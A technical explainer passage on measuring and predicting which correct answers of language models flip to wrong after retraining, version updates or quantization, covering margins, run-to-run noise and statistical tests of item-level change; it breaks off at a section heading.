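# Predicting Which Correct Model Behaviors Will Flip Under Retraining

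## What it means for a correct behavior to flip

One question in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test for language models, asks for the loudest animal on Earth. Alibaba's Qwen2.5, released in September 2024, picks the blue whale, the answer in the key. Its successor Qwen3, released in April 2025, picks the howler monkey. This example comes from *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026), in which Qwen3 scored about four points higher than Qwen2.5 on average.

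An item that the old model gets right and the new model gets wrong is a negative flip. The reverse is a positive flip. Both terms come from *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), a paper on image recognition that gives the example of a photo program whose improved version mislabels pictures the old one sorted correctly. Developers often retrain models to add knowledge, correct faults or adapt them to a new task, and the gains usually come with some negative flips. Higher average accuracy does little for someone who relied on an answer that is now wrong. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues, 2024) describes a lender whose updated model rejects applicants whom the earlier model would have approved. If developers could predict which answers were at risk, they could test those first or protect them during training.

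### From scores to an answer

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its weights. It takes in a text and computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next; Qwen2.5 has about 150,000 tokens to choose from. A formula named softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the score of option $i$, its probability is

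$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

so every probability is positive and together they add up to 1.

On a multiple-choice question, comparing the options is enough. Suppose four options score 3.0, 2.6, 0.5 and 0, and the first is correct. Softmax gives them probabilities of 55%, 37%, 5% and 3%. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the model answers with the first option. Its confidence, the probability it gives its own answer, is 55%. Its margin, the gap between the correct answer and the strongest alternative, is 0.4. The margin is the same in scores or log probabilities because the softmax denominator cancels.

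Confidence and margin are usually correlated, but they can differ. An answer at 55% may have one alternative at 37% or nine at 5% each, and it is much less likely to flip in the second case. When the model is highly confident in a wrong answer, the margin is negative.

If retraining then lowers the first score by 0.3 and raises the second by 0.2, the probabilities become 44% and 48%, and the answer is now wrong. This small change in the scores flips the answer because the answer is always the top-scoring option. If the margin had been 3 instead of 0.4, the same change would not have flipped it.

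Longer answers complicate this. A language model produces text one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. The usual measure of confidence for a whole answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a question $x$ is the mean log-probability per token,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written. Taking the mean stops long answers from looking doubtful merely because they are long. It also means that one shaky step in a calculation can disappear among hundreds of safe tokens. Many systems, moreover, do not decode greedily but draw each token at random according to its probability. The same model can then be right on one attempt and wrong on the next, and the better description of its behavior is a pass probability: the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

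### Four kinds of retraining

Training adjusts the weights step by step to make the desired output more probable. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. Yan and colleagues list what determines the final model: the architecture (how the network is built), the training method, the data and the starting weights. Kinds of retraining differ in how many of these they change.

The mildest kind of retraining is a rerun with a new random seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator. In the language-model runs of *PolyPythias* (2025), the seed sets only the initial weights and the order of the training data. Such a rerun often has nearly the same average accuracy as the original, but it can get different items right. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of an image classifier, ResNet-152, that differed only in their starting weights. Each was right on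 78.3% of the test images, yet they gave different answers on 10.4% of them. This share is called their churn. Because the accuracies are equal, swapping one copy for the other loses as many correct answers as it gains. Up to 5.2% of the images therefore flip from right to wrong, or fewer if some of the disagreements are between two wrong labels.

Random seeds also matter when runs start from the same pretrained model. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) trained the language model RoBERTa-large five times on each of 13 tasks and compared the runs in pairs. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, average accuracy was 85.1% and two runs were both right on 82.4% of the items, so under 3% of all items flip from right to wrong in a typical rerun. On COPA, where the task is to pick the likelier cause or effect of an event, accuracy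 was 73.2% but two runs were both right on only 57% of the items. About 16% of all items therefore flip from right to wrong, which is more than a fifth of those the earlier run got right. Five seeds and one older model are weak evidence for general rates, but the difference between the tasks is large.

A rerun on changed data uses the same training recipe with different examples, which is how commercial classifiers are ordinarily retrained. Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues imitated this in *Launch and Iterate* (2016) by training a first model on 4,000 examples with 84 input features and a second on 5,000 examples with 89. Changing the seed is not a full substitute for changing the data. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) compared models trained on different samples of the same data. Combining models trained on resampled data lowered the churn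 in every repetition, while ensembles that varied only the training run did not lower it consistently.

Fine-tuning starts from the old model's weights and continues training, typically on a much smaller and narrower set of examples, such as legal documents or a company's support tickets. The architecture stays the same, but the new material pulls the weights in a particular direction, which a new seed does not. Fine-tuning can also damage behavior that has no answer key. In the legal-domain experiments of *CapTrack* (2026), fine-tuning on instructions reduced how fully models answered requests by 0.9% for the Qwen family, 14.1% for Llama and 18.5% for Gemma. These figures are averages over a capability rather than counts of flips, but they show that the same kind of update can be nearly harmless to one family of models and do substantial harm to another.

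Replacing a model with a new version may change everything at once, as in the switch from the blue whale to the howler monkey. Qwen2.5 was trained on 18 trillion tokens, according to Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024). Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion, and the number of languages rose from 29 to 119, according to Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 has 28 layers, while the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 has 36 and a modified attention mechanism (the part of the network that relates tokens to one another). After the initial training on text, Qwen3 also went through new stages that let it reason at length before answering. The two versions are still connected, since the developers used Qwen2.5 models to extract text from documents and write synthetic training data for Qwen3. But with so many changes, nobody could attribute the loss of the blue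 whale answer to any one of them.

Users of commercial models encounter this kind of retraining whenever they switch their software to a newer model. In one test of judging whether documents match a search query, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite got wrong 5.7% of the judgments that 3.1 Flash Lite had gotten right, according to *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026).

### What two accuracy scores leave open

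Published comparisons between an old and a new model usually consist of two averages, which give little information about flips. Cormier and colleagues give an example in which model A is right on 90% of items and model B on 91%. At best, B keeps everything A had right and corrects one more item in 100, so churn is 1% and there are no negative flips. At worst, B corrects all ten of A's errors per 100 items but makes nine new ones on items that A had right, so churn is 19%.

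Two models with error rates of 10% and 9% can disagree on anywhere from 1% to 19% of items. The maximum is the sum of the error rates, because at least one model must be wrong wherever they disagree. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) uses the same arithmetic. If $G$ answers are gained and $L$ are lost out of $N$ items, accuracy changes by $(G-L)/N$, so gaining one answer and losing none gives the same result as gaining ten and losing nine. Finding $L$ requires comparing the models item by item, as *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) does before and after each stage of training.

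If the two models' errors were independent, B would be wrong on 9% of the items A gets right, or 8.1% of all items, which is close to the worst case. Yan and colleagues divide the observed rate of negative flips by the rate expected from independent errors. When one image network was trained twice, with error rates of 30.24% and 30.29%, the second copy misclassified 6.44% of all images after the first had classified them correctly. That is about 30% of the rate expected from independent errors, so two such copies share many of their mistakes, but far from all.

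Yan and colleagues report flips as a percentage of all test items, while Sheng and Lu report them as a percentage of the items the old model got right. If the old model got 90 of 100 items right and the new model gets 9 of those wrong, the first figure is 9% and the second is 10%. The two figures can differ widely when the old model is weak.

Churn also makes it harder to show that a new model is better. In the best case above, B is right in every disagreement, and Cormier and colleagues calculate that labeling ten of them is enough to show that B is better. In the worst case, B is right in only ten of every 19 disagreements, and almost 1,000 must be labeled.

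### The prediction problem

The task, then, is this: given an item that the old model gets right, estimate the chance that the new model gets it wrong. In symbols, with $c = 1$ for a correct answer and $c = 0$ for an incorrect one, the quantity wanted for an item $x$ is

$$P(c_{\text{new}}(x) = 0 \mid c_{\text{old}}(x) = 1)$$

For reruns, one can estimate this chance by training a hundred copies with different seeds and counting how many fail on the item. A new version exists only once, so the howler monkey answer either appears or does not. A predicted risk of 20% can therefore be checked only across many items with the same prediction, about a fifth of which should flip.

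Most studies test whether a signal ranks items correctly by their risk of flipping, rather than estimating each item's probability of flipping. They usually measure this with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen flip has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-flip. Suppose two items flip, with risk scores of 0.8 and 0.3, and three do not, with scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The flip has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1 (Google, *Machine Learning Glossary*).

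A signal with a good AUROC can still be of limited practical use when flips are rare. For example, if 30 of 1,000 correct answers will flip and the signal has an AUROC of 0.80, the average flip will rank below a fifth of the 970 answers that won't flip, or 194 of them. A tester with time to check only 50 answers would miss many of the flips.

When a signal becomes available matters at least as much as how accurate it is. Signals available before retraining begins include the old model's confidence and margin, its consistency when someone rephrases the question, its reliance on shallow cues, and its record on the item during earlier training, if the developers kept the checkpoints. They also include the content of the planned update, as far as the developers know it, and disagreement between retrained copies of the old model, though measuring this takes extra training runs. Watson-Daniels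 and colleagues assume in their theoretical analysis that only the first model is available. Developers can use these early signals to decide whether to retrain at all, and on what.

Other signals, such as the new model's confidence or the distance between the old and new probabilities for the same question, are available only after retraining. By then the flip has happened, and anyone with an answer key can find it by running the test again. These signals are useful on live requests, where there is no answer key and the operator must decide which answers to send to a human reviewer or back to the old model. They have an advantage over signals available before retraining because they draw on the model whose errors they predict. A high AUROC from the new model's confidence therefore doesn't show that anyone could have foreseen the flip.

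### The thin-margin hypothesis

Intuitively, a correct answer held by a small margin should flip easily, and the arithmetic of the four options makes this plausible. If $m$ is the old margin and $\delta$ is the change in margin from retraining, the answer flips when $m + \delta$ falls below zero. If the changes follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1, an answer with a margin of 0.4 flips 34% of the time, and an answer with a margin of 3 flips about once in 700 times.

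That calculation assumes that the change in margin has the same spread for every item, and there is no reason why it should. Fine-tuning on legal text may barely change the margin on a question about whales but greatly change the margins on questions about contracts. If the changes for contract questions have a standard deviation of 3, a contract question with a margin of 3 flips 16% of the time, far more often than you would expect from its margin alone. The update may also shift margins in one direction instead of raising some and lowering others. For long answers, it is also unclear which margin to measure.

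In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), repeated runs of image classifiers disagreed more on misclassified images than on correctly classified ones, which gives the intuition some early support. The runs also disagreed on correctly classified images, and the paper examines whether such changes come from tiny differences near a tie or from substantial shifts in the probabilities. The answer determines how useful the margin is for predicting negative flips. If most flips start from near-ties, the old model alone provides much of the information needed to predict them. If many start from wide margins, predicting them requires other information, such as what the new training data contain.

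## How to tell a real flip from noise

To judge a predictor of negative flips, researchers need to know which questions flipped from right to wrong. Most test each model on every question once. But a language model often answers the same question differently on different attempts, so questions can flip between two runs of a single model. A predictor can then score well by identifying questions with unstable answers, whether or not retraining changed them.

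### Two negative flip rates

The negative flip rate of Yan and colleagues is a share of all test items, while that of Sheng and Lu is a share of the items the old model got right. Dividing by the old model's accuracy converts one into the other:

$$\text{NFR}_{\text{old}} = \frac{\text{NFR}_{\text{all}}}{\text{accuracy of the old model}}$$

In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) measured the rate over all items for language model updates. For each task, they trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on each base model and then compared the adapted versions. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding, switching from Llama 1 to Llama 2 raised accuracy only from 72.7% to 72.9%, but 10.3% of the items flipped from right to wrong.

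In *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020) measured the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model keeps, which is the complement of Sheng and Lu's rate. They also recommend reporting how many of the new model's errors the old model also made, because a very accurate new model can lose few correct answers and still make most of its errors where users don't expect them.

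For Llama on HellaSwag, 10.3% of all items flipped, or 14.1% of the items the old model had answered correctly. The gap is far wider for Microsoft's Phi 1, which solved only 3.4% of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K. When Echterhoff and colleagues replaced it with Phi 1.5, 2.0% of all items flipped, which is 59% of the problems Phi 1 had solved. Sheng and Lu's form, which counts flips as a share of previously correct items, is the one that matters for prediction because it gives the average risk that a currently correct answer will flip.

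Both rates also depend on the new model's accuracy. A model that is wrong on 5% of items can't have negative flips on more than 5% of them. This complicates the main result of *MUSCLE*, a training method for reducing flips. The method trains a further adapter to imitate the old model wherever the adapter predicts the wrong token, and the ordinary new model everywhere else. On HellaSwag it cut negative flips from 10.3% to 6.1% of items, or by about 40%. But it also raised accuracy to 79.5%, which by itself removes some flips. As a share of the rate expected if the two models' errors were independent, the measure Yan and colleagues recommend, flips fell from 52% to 41%, or by about a fifth.

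Summaries have no answer key, so Echterhoff and colleagues counted a summary as worse if its ROUGE-1 score, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, dropped at all. By that standard, 49% of the summaries got worse in the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, while the average score rose slightly. If the scores had moved up and down at random, about the same share would have dropped.

### Flips without retraining

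Suppose the old model passes an item with probability $p_{\text{old}}$ and the new model with probability $p_{\text{new}}$. If each gets one independent attempt, the item shows up as a negative flip with probability

$$p_{\text{old}}\,(1 - p_{\text{new}})$$

If each model answers once, an item with a pass probability of 0.5 in both models appears as a negative flip 25% of the time and as a positive flip another 25%, even though its pass probability hasn't changed. The rate of each kind of flip falls to 9% when the pass probability is 0.9 in both models, and to 1% when it is 0.99. Comparing single answers can also miss real losses. If retraining lowers an item's pass probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the comparison shows a negative flip only 36% of the time.

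Run-to-run noise can make a predictor look excellent even if it can't predict the effects of retraining. For example, a model might always pass 900 items on a 1,000-item test and have a 0.5 probability of passing each of the other 100. If we run this model twice and treat the second run as a new version, about 50 of the unstable items will be right in the first run, and about 25 of those will be wrong in the second. These are the only negative flips. A score that only separates unstable items from stable ones will then have an AUROC of about 0.99 on the roughly 950 items that were right in the first run, even though there was no retraining. Instability may still help predict what retraining does, but to show this, a study needs flips beyond those that rerunning the same model produces. Running the old model twice and computing the same AUROC would be a simple control.

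The noise in current models is large enough to matter. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), two runs of the same models gave different results on 221 of 4,116 model-query pairs (5.4%). Gemini 3.7 Flash's results did not change on any query, while DeepSeek V4 Flash's changed on 10.9%. These figures count changes in both directions, so about half are negative flips if both are equally common.

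*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compares the effect of changing a prompt with run-to-run noise. Swapping the practice examples in the prompt changed 14.4% of GPT-5.4's answers and 11.4% of GPT-5.5's, but this was only 1.2 to 1.3 times as much as the models' answers varied when the prompt stayed the same. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-VL, the swap changed just under 7% of answers, which was 3.4 to 4.5 times their noise. Most of the change in the GPT models' answers was therefore run-to-run variation, though the percentages alone would make those models look very sensitive to the examples.

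Many studies try to avoid the problem by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, to zero. The model then picks the highest-scoring token at every step (greedy decoding), but its answers can still vary because computers round their sums, which makes the result depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the order of addition inside a language model can depend on which other requests the server is processing at the same time. These tiny differences can change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores the model picks, and the rest of a long answer may then differ.

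*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested greedy decoding under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. The outputs varied across these combinations in BF16, a common 16-bit number format that stores few digits, but hardly varied in a 32-bit format.

*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* measures flips between Gemini versions from single answers at temperature zero. As a stability check, the study ran three repeats with the larger Gemini Flash models, and average accuracy varied by less than 0.1 points. This doesn't rule out noise in the flips, because flips in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. The study also assumes that open models run locally are fully deterministic at temperature zero, but the tests of different hardware contradict this.

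Sheng and Lu likewise took one greedy answer from each model. Such flips are real for someone who runs exactly that setup, because they no longer get the answer they used to get. They are weaker evidence that retraining damaged anything, because an item whose top two answers were nearly tied might have flipped after almost any change.

### Correcting for lucky guesses

On multiple-choice tests, some noise comes from guessing. A model that guessed right before retraining and wrong afterward hasn't forgotten anything. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* uses only the accuracy scores before and after retraining and the number of answer options to estimate how many flips come from guessing.

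The method assumes that a model either knows an answer or picks at random among $k$ options. With four options, every lucky guess comes with three unlucky ones on average. A model with an accuracy of 70% is wrong on 30% of items, so it must have guessed right on another 10% and known the remaining 60%. In general, a model with accuracy $a$ gets a share $(1-a)/(k-1)$ of the items right by luck. Multiplying this by the new model's error rate gives the expected share of chance flips:

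$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{old}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{new}})$$

If accuracy rises from 70% to 75% on a four-option test, the old model got 10% of items right by luck and the new model gets 25% wrong. The formula gives a chance flip rate of 10% × 25%, or 2.5% of all items. If 8% of items flipped from right to wrong, subtracting 2.5% leaves a corrected rate of 5.5%. The method sets any negative result to zero.

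The multiplication assumes that the new model is no more likely to fail on items the old model guessed on than on any others. This is doubtful because questions that were too hard before retraining often still are. Suppose the update only added knowledge, so that the old model guessed on 40% of the items and the new model guesses on 33.3%, all of them among that 40%. If the two models guess independently, chance flips from right to wrong make up 33.3% × 1/4 × 3/4 = 6.25% of all items, two and a half times the correction. A model that repeats its old guesses would produce fewer chance flips, possibly none. The true figure depends on how much the guesses overlap, which can't be calculated from the two accuracy scores.

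Real items also don't divide cleanly into known and guessed ones. The models in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting* reasoned in writing before they answered, with some randomness in their decoding, so a model capable of answering a question could still get it wrong in one attempt out of five. The correction ignores such errors. It also doesn't identify which flips came from lucky guesses, so it can improve an estimate of the overall rate but can't remove those flips from the list used to test a predictor. Removing them requires more than one attempt at each item.

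### The Reliable Change Index

Collecting several answers to each question makes even comparisons of average scores much more precise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates noise due to the choice of questions from noise due to variation in a model's answers to the same question. The second is typically larger when two models answer the same questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest detectable difference between typical models is about 8 points with one answer per problem. Averaging over many answers reduces it to 2 to 4 points.

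*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) uses repeated answers to study individual items. The method comes from clinical psychology, where therapists need to know whether a patient's score has changed by more than the questionnaire's measurement error. Here, each test item takes the place of a patient. Two pairs of models (Llama 3 and 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3) answered 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times each at a temperature of 0.7. An item's score $p$ is the share of the ten answers that are correct.

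The calculation first estimates how repeatable the scores are. It splits each item's ten answers at random into two halves and correlates the halves across items, with an adjustment for their shorter length. From this reliability $r$ and the standard deviation of the scores, it computes a measurement error for each model, and combines the two:

$$\text{SEM} = \text{SD}(p)\sqrt{1-r}, \qquad S_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\text{SEM}_{\text{old}}^2 + \text{SEM}_{\text{new}}^2}$$

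The Reliable Change Index of an item is the change in its score divided by this combined error:

$$\text{RCI} = \frac{p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}}}{S_{\text{diff}}}$$

Values above 1.96 count as reliable improvement and values below −1.96 as reliable deterioration. For Llama, $S_{\text{diff}}$ was 0.085, so a change of two answers out of ten was enough to count as reliable.

By this measure, 11.0% of the items improved and 10.3% deteriorated between Llama 3 and 3.1, while average accuracy rose by 1.6 points. Between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, 15.3% improved and 12.7% deteriorated. Llama got worse at physics, and Qwen got worse at law. The items that changed reliably were mostly different in the two families, and the correlation between their index values was only 0.11.

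However, the index classifies too many differences as reliable for items of middling difficulty. It uses one measurement error for all items, and that error is small because the model got many items right every time or wrong every time. If an item has a pass probability of 0.5 both before and after retraining, two sets of ten answers will differ by at least two correct answers about half the time, and the index will count each such difference as reliable.

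Cacioli also compared the counts with those obtained after randomly shuffling the version labels. Llama's count exceeded the range expected by chance, but Qwen's 254 deteriorated items fell below the upper limit of 299. It is unclear how much this comparison shows. Tossing a coin for the direction of each of Qwen's 560 changed items gives almost exactly the same limit, and a test of that kind would check whether gains and losses are unbalanced, not whether the changes exceed noise.

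Cacioli's analysis makes strong answers look more fragile than they are, so one of its findings seems to contradict the thin-margin hypothesis. Of the 187 Llama items that the old model got right at least 80% of the time, 105 deteriorated and none improved, while 163 of the 454 items with low scores improved and none deteriorated. But an item with a score of 1 cannot improve, and one at 0.9 can rise by only 0.1, which is less than the index requires. The analysis also excluded every item that both models always got right, so the 187 leave out the most stable strong answers.

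Luck can also make an item seem to get worse. An item with a true pass probability of 0.8 gets ten out of ten about 11% of the time. On the next ten attempts it will typically score about eight, and the index will record a reliable deterioration even though the pass probability hasn't changed. This is regression toward the mean, and it will affect any predictor that uses a score from the same answers that define the flip. Using one batch of old-model answers for the predictor and another to define the flip would avoid it.

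For Llama, Cacioli compared the index with single greedy answers. Greedy answers flagged 329 items as changed in either direction, but 83 of these showed no reliable change according to the index. Greedy answers also missed 179 (42%) of the 425 items that changed according to the index. Cacioli says that greedy answers falsely flagged 25% of unchanged items, but the 83 items are 25% of the flagged items and about 5% of the unchanged ones.

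### Fifty answers per item

Ten answers leave a lot of uncertainty about a single item. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) collected 50 answers per item from each of three OpenAI models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol), for a total of 135,000 answers in July and August 2026. They used 900 items, with 500 from SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge), 100 from Omni-MATH hard (olympiad mathematics) and 300 from IFBench (following precise instructions).

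Xu and Wu ran a Fisher exact test for each item and each pair of models. The test pools the 100 answers, 50 from each model, and calculates how often randomly dividing them into two groups of 50 would produce a split at least as uneven as the real one. If the old model was right 45 times and the new one 30 times, that probability is roughly one in 1,000. A difference between 45 and 40 correct answers could easily be due to chance.

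At the usual 5% threshold, testing 500 unchanged items could produce up to 25 false alarms. Xu and Wu therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items at 5% or less. It ranks the $n$ probabilities from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 times its rank divided by $n$, and flags that item and all those ranked before it as significant. Xu and Wu also required the pass rate to move by at least 20 percentage points, to exclude detectable but trivial changes.

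As a final check, Xu and Wu pooled each item's 100 answers, assigned the version labels at random and repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times. In at least 95% of these shuffles, the procedure flagged no items as changed. This is much stronger evidence than the Reliable Change Index that the flagged changes are more than sampling noise. But Xu and Wu queried the models one after another, so a change in OpenAI's servers between those periods would also look like a difference between models.

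| Update | Test | Change in average (points) | Items reliably improved | Items reliably regressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
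| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | Omni-MATH hard | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

In the six comparisons where the average rose, between 4.4% and 8.3% of items reliably regressed. Olympiad mathematics had the largest gain, 7.3 points, but 6 of its 100 problems regressed.

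These rates differ from both forms of negative flip rate because they count a fall in an item's pass rate from 40% to 10% as a regression, although the old model usually got the item wrong. The rates also come from tests that Xu and Wu chose because the models were still inconsistent on them. They rejected MMLU-Pro after a trial in which only 2 of 30 items had a pass rate between 10% and 90% for any of the three models. Tests that the models have nearly mastered would probably show fewer regressions.

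Xu and Wu then drew one of the 50 answers at random for each item and model to imitate an ordinary single-answer comparison. This gave 175 negative flips among the 2,700 item-update pairs in all nine comparisons.

| Result from 50 answers per model | Pairs | Negative flips in single answers | Share that flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliably regressed | 202 | 87 | 43% |
| Inconclusive | 375 | 54 | 14% |
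| Practically unchanged | 1,868 | 26 | 1.4% |
| Reliably improved | 255 | 8 | 3% |

Only 87 of the 175 apparent flips in single answers, about half, were reliable regressions. Single answers also missed 115 of the 202 reliable regressions, and in ten of those cases they showed a positive flip. Another 54 apparent flips were inconclusive, and some of these may reflect real changes that were too small to establish with 50 answers. The nine comparisons also overlap because each model appears in two of the three updates. Even with these limitations, single answers are an unreliable way to identify regressions, because the remaining 34 apparent flips fell on items that were practically unchanged or had reliably improved.

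Instability is most misleading among the inconclusive items. They flipped about ten times as often as the practically unchanged items, so a signal that only detects unstable items would get credit for predicting many of these flips.

Bad labels also lower the scores of good predictors. A detector that flagged exactly the 202 reliable regressions would have an AUROC of only 0.73 when scored against the single-answer flips over all 2,700 pairs. An AUROC from single answers can therefore be too high for a signal that tracks instability and too low for one that tracks real change.

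### Changes in format

Even when each question is repeated 50 times, an apparent flip can depend on how the grader defines a correct answer. IFBench has two automatic graders. The strict one checks the reply as written, and the loose one checks it again after removing some surface formatting. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the average score fell by 3.9 points under strict grading and by 0.04 points under loose grading, so nearly all of the net decline was due to formatting. Replies that passed only the loose check rose from 5.1% to 9.0% of the total.

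Whether this is a real regression depends on who or what uses the reply. A person may not notice a stray heading or a pair of asterisks, but a program that expects an exact format may fail. Xu and Wu treat the strict result as primary for that reason. The comparison covers only averages, so individual items may still have flipped in either direction under loose grading.

The same problem affects measurements of forgotten knowledge. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting*, some models trained on programming answered with a number when the question required an option's letter, or put their answer inside Python code. The grader could then record a flip even when the model had not lost the fact. Signals such as a small margin between two options might predict a lost fact, but there is little reason to expect them to predict a switch to writing answers as code.

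## Low confidence and small margins

The thin-margin hypothesis has a simple formula. If an update's random changes to the margins follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, an answer with margin $m$ flips with probability

$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$.

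| Margin divided by σ | Chance of a flip |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% |
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% |

As the margin grows, the chance of a flip falls slowly at first and then very quickly, so the number of flips depends mostly on how many answers have margins below about 2σ. Among 1,000 correct answers, 100 with a margin of 0.5σ would produce about 31 flips, while the other 900, with a margin of 3σ, would produce about one.

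The size of the update also determines how well the margin can rank answers by risk. If σ is small, only near-ties can flip, and the margin separates them almost perfectly from the rest. If σ is much larger than most margins, nearly every answer is at risk and the margin hardly helps to rank them.

### Evidence from quantization

To save memory, developers often round a model's weights to 4 or 8 bits each instead of 16. Unlike retraining, this rounding, called quantization, changes the weights without teaching the model anything, so the formula has a good chance of working for it.

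In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) tested six quantization methods on seven tasks. Accuracy changed by no more than about 2 points, yet up to 13.6% of answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. For each question, they measured the gap in probability between the model's top two options. On MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, the gap in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 averaged 0.76 for right answers and 0.43 for wrong ones. One 4-bit method changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. Average accuracy hardly moved because wrong answers were less stable, and enough of them became right to roughly offset the losses.

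Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, tested the formula itself on reward models, which score candidate answers. Each test item is a pair of answers, one better than the other, and the margin is the difference between their scores. They measured σ from how much 4-bit quantization changed the margins, rather than fitting it to the flips. In all 30 combinations of model and quantization method, between 89% and 100% of the flips had margins below 2σ, close to the 98% that the formula implies if margins of every size are equally common. With one of the methods, 25% of the smallest model's comparisons had margins below 2σ, but only 7% of the largest model's did, so the larger model's decisions were much more stable.

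The formula did less well at predicting how many answers would flip. It predicted too many flips in all 30 cases, typically by 20% to 45%, but too few in two of six other tests, in which general-purpose language models chose between two answers. In the worst case, it predicted that 23.6% of answers would flip, and 37.6% did, because these models also flipped decisions with margins of 3σ to 5σ. One possible reason is that many margins shifted in the same direction. Since σ measures only the spread of the changes, it would not reflect such a shift.

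The margin ranked answers by flip risk very well, with an AUROC of 0.93. The bell curve did not improve the ranking, because any formula in which risk falls as the margin grows puts the answers in the same order. However, the 0.93 also covers decisions the model originally got wrong. These usually have smaller margins and flip more often, so the AUROC for negative flips among correct answers could be lower. Computing σ requires both models, so before retraining, a developer would have to estimate it from earlier updates or trial runs.

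Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, found a similar concentration using confidence instead of the margin. They quantized two Cloudflare models that choose one option from a fixed list, and compared the answers on 31,275 questions. The smaller model's confidence was below 70% on 16.3% of the questions. Those questions accounted for 86% to 100% of the changed answers, depending on the quantized version.

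| Build of the smaller model | Answers changed | Share of changes below 70% confidence | Highest confidence of a changed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 (8-bit) | 183 | 100% | 66% |
| FP8 (8-bit) | 374 | 98% | 87% |
| Q4_K_M (4-bit) | 1,108 | 90% | 94% |
| NVFP4 (4-bit) | 1,426 | 86% | 97% |

Even the NVFP4 build changed only 11 of the 18,125 answers with at least 90% confidence. Just over half of its 1,426 total changes were negative flips. Run-to-run noise can't explain most of the 4-bit effect. On a subset of 2,400 questions, restarting the server or switching software with the same weights changed at most 0.9% of answers, while the 4-bit builds changed 3.5% to 5.8%.

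The table also shows that confidence becomes less useful as the disturbance grows. Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, saw the same thing when they rounded the weights of a 421-million-parameter decision model to fewer and fewer bits. At 8 bits, 0.5% of decisions changed, and the original margin predicted which ones with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.91 at 4 bits, where 5.4% changed, and to 0.78 at 3 bits, where 15.3% changed. Retraining can easily resemble the 3-bit case more than the 8-bit one. Switching from Llama 1 to Llama 2 turned 10.3% of HellaSwag items from right to wrong, not counting changes in the other direction.

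### How retraining differs

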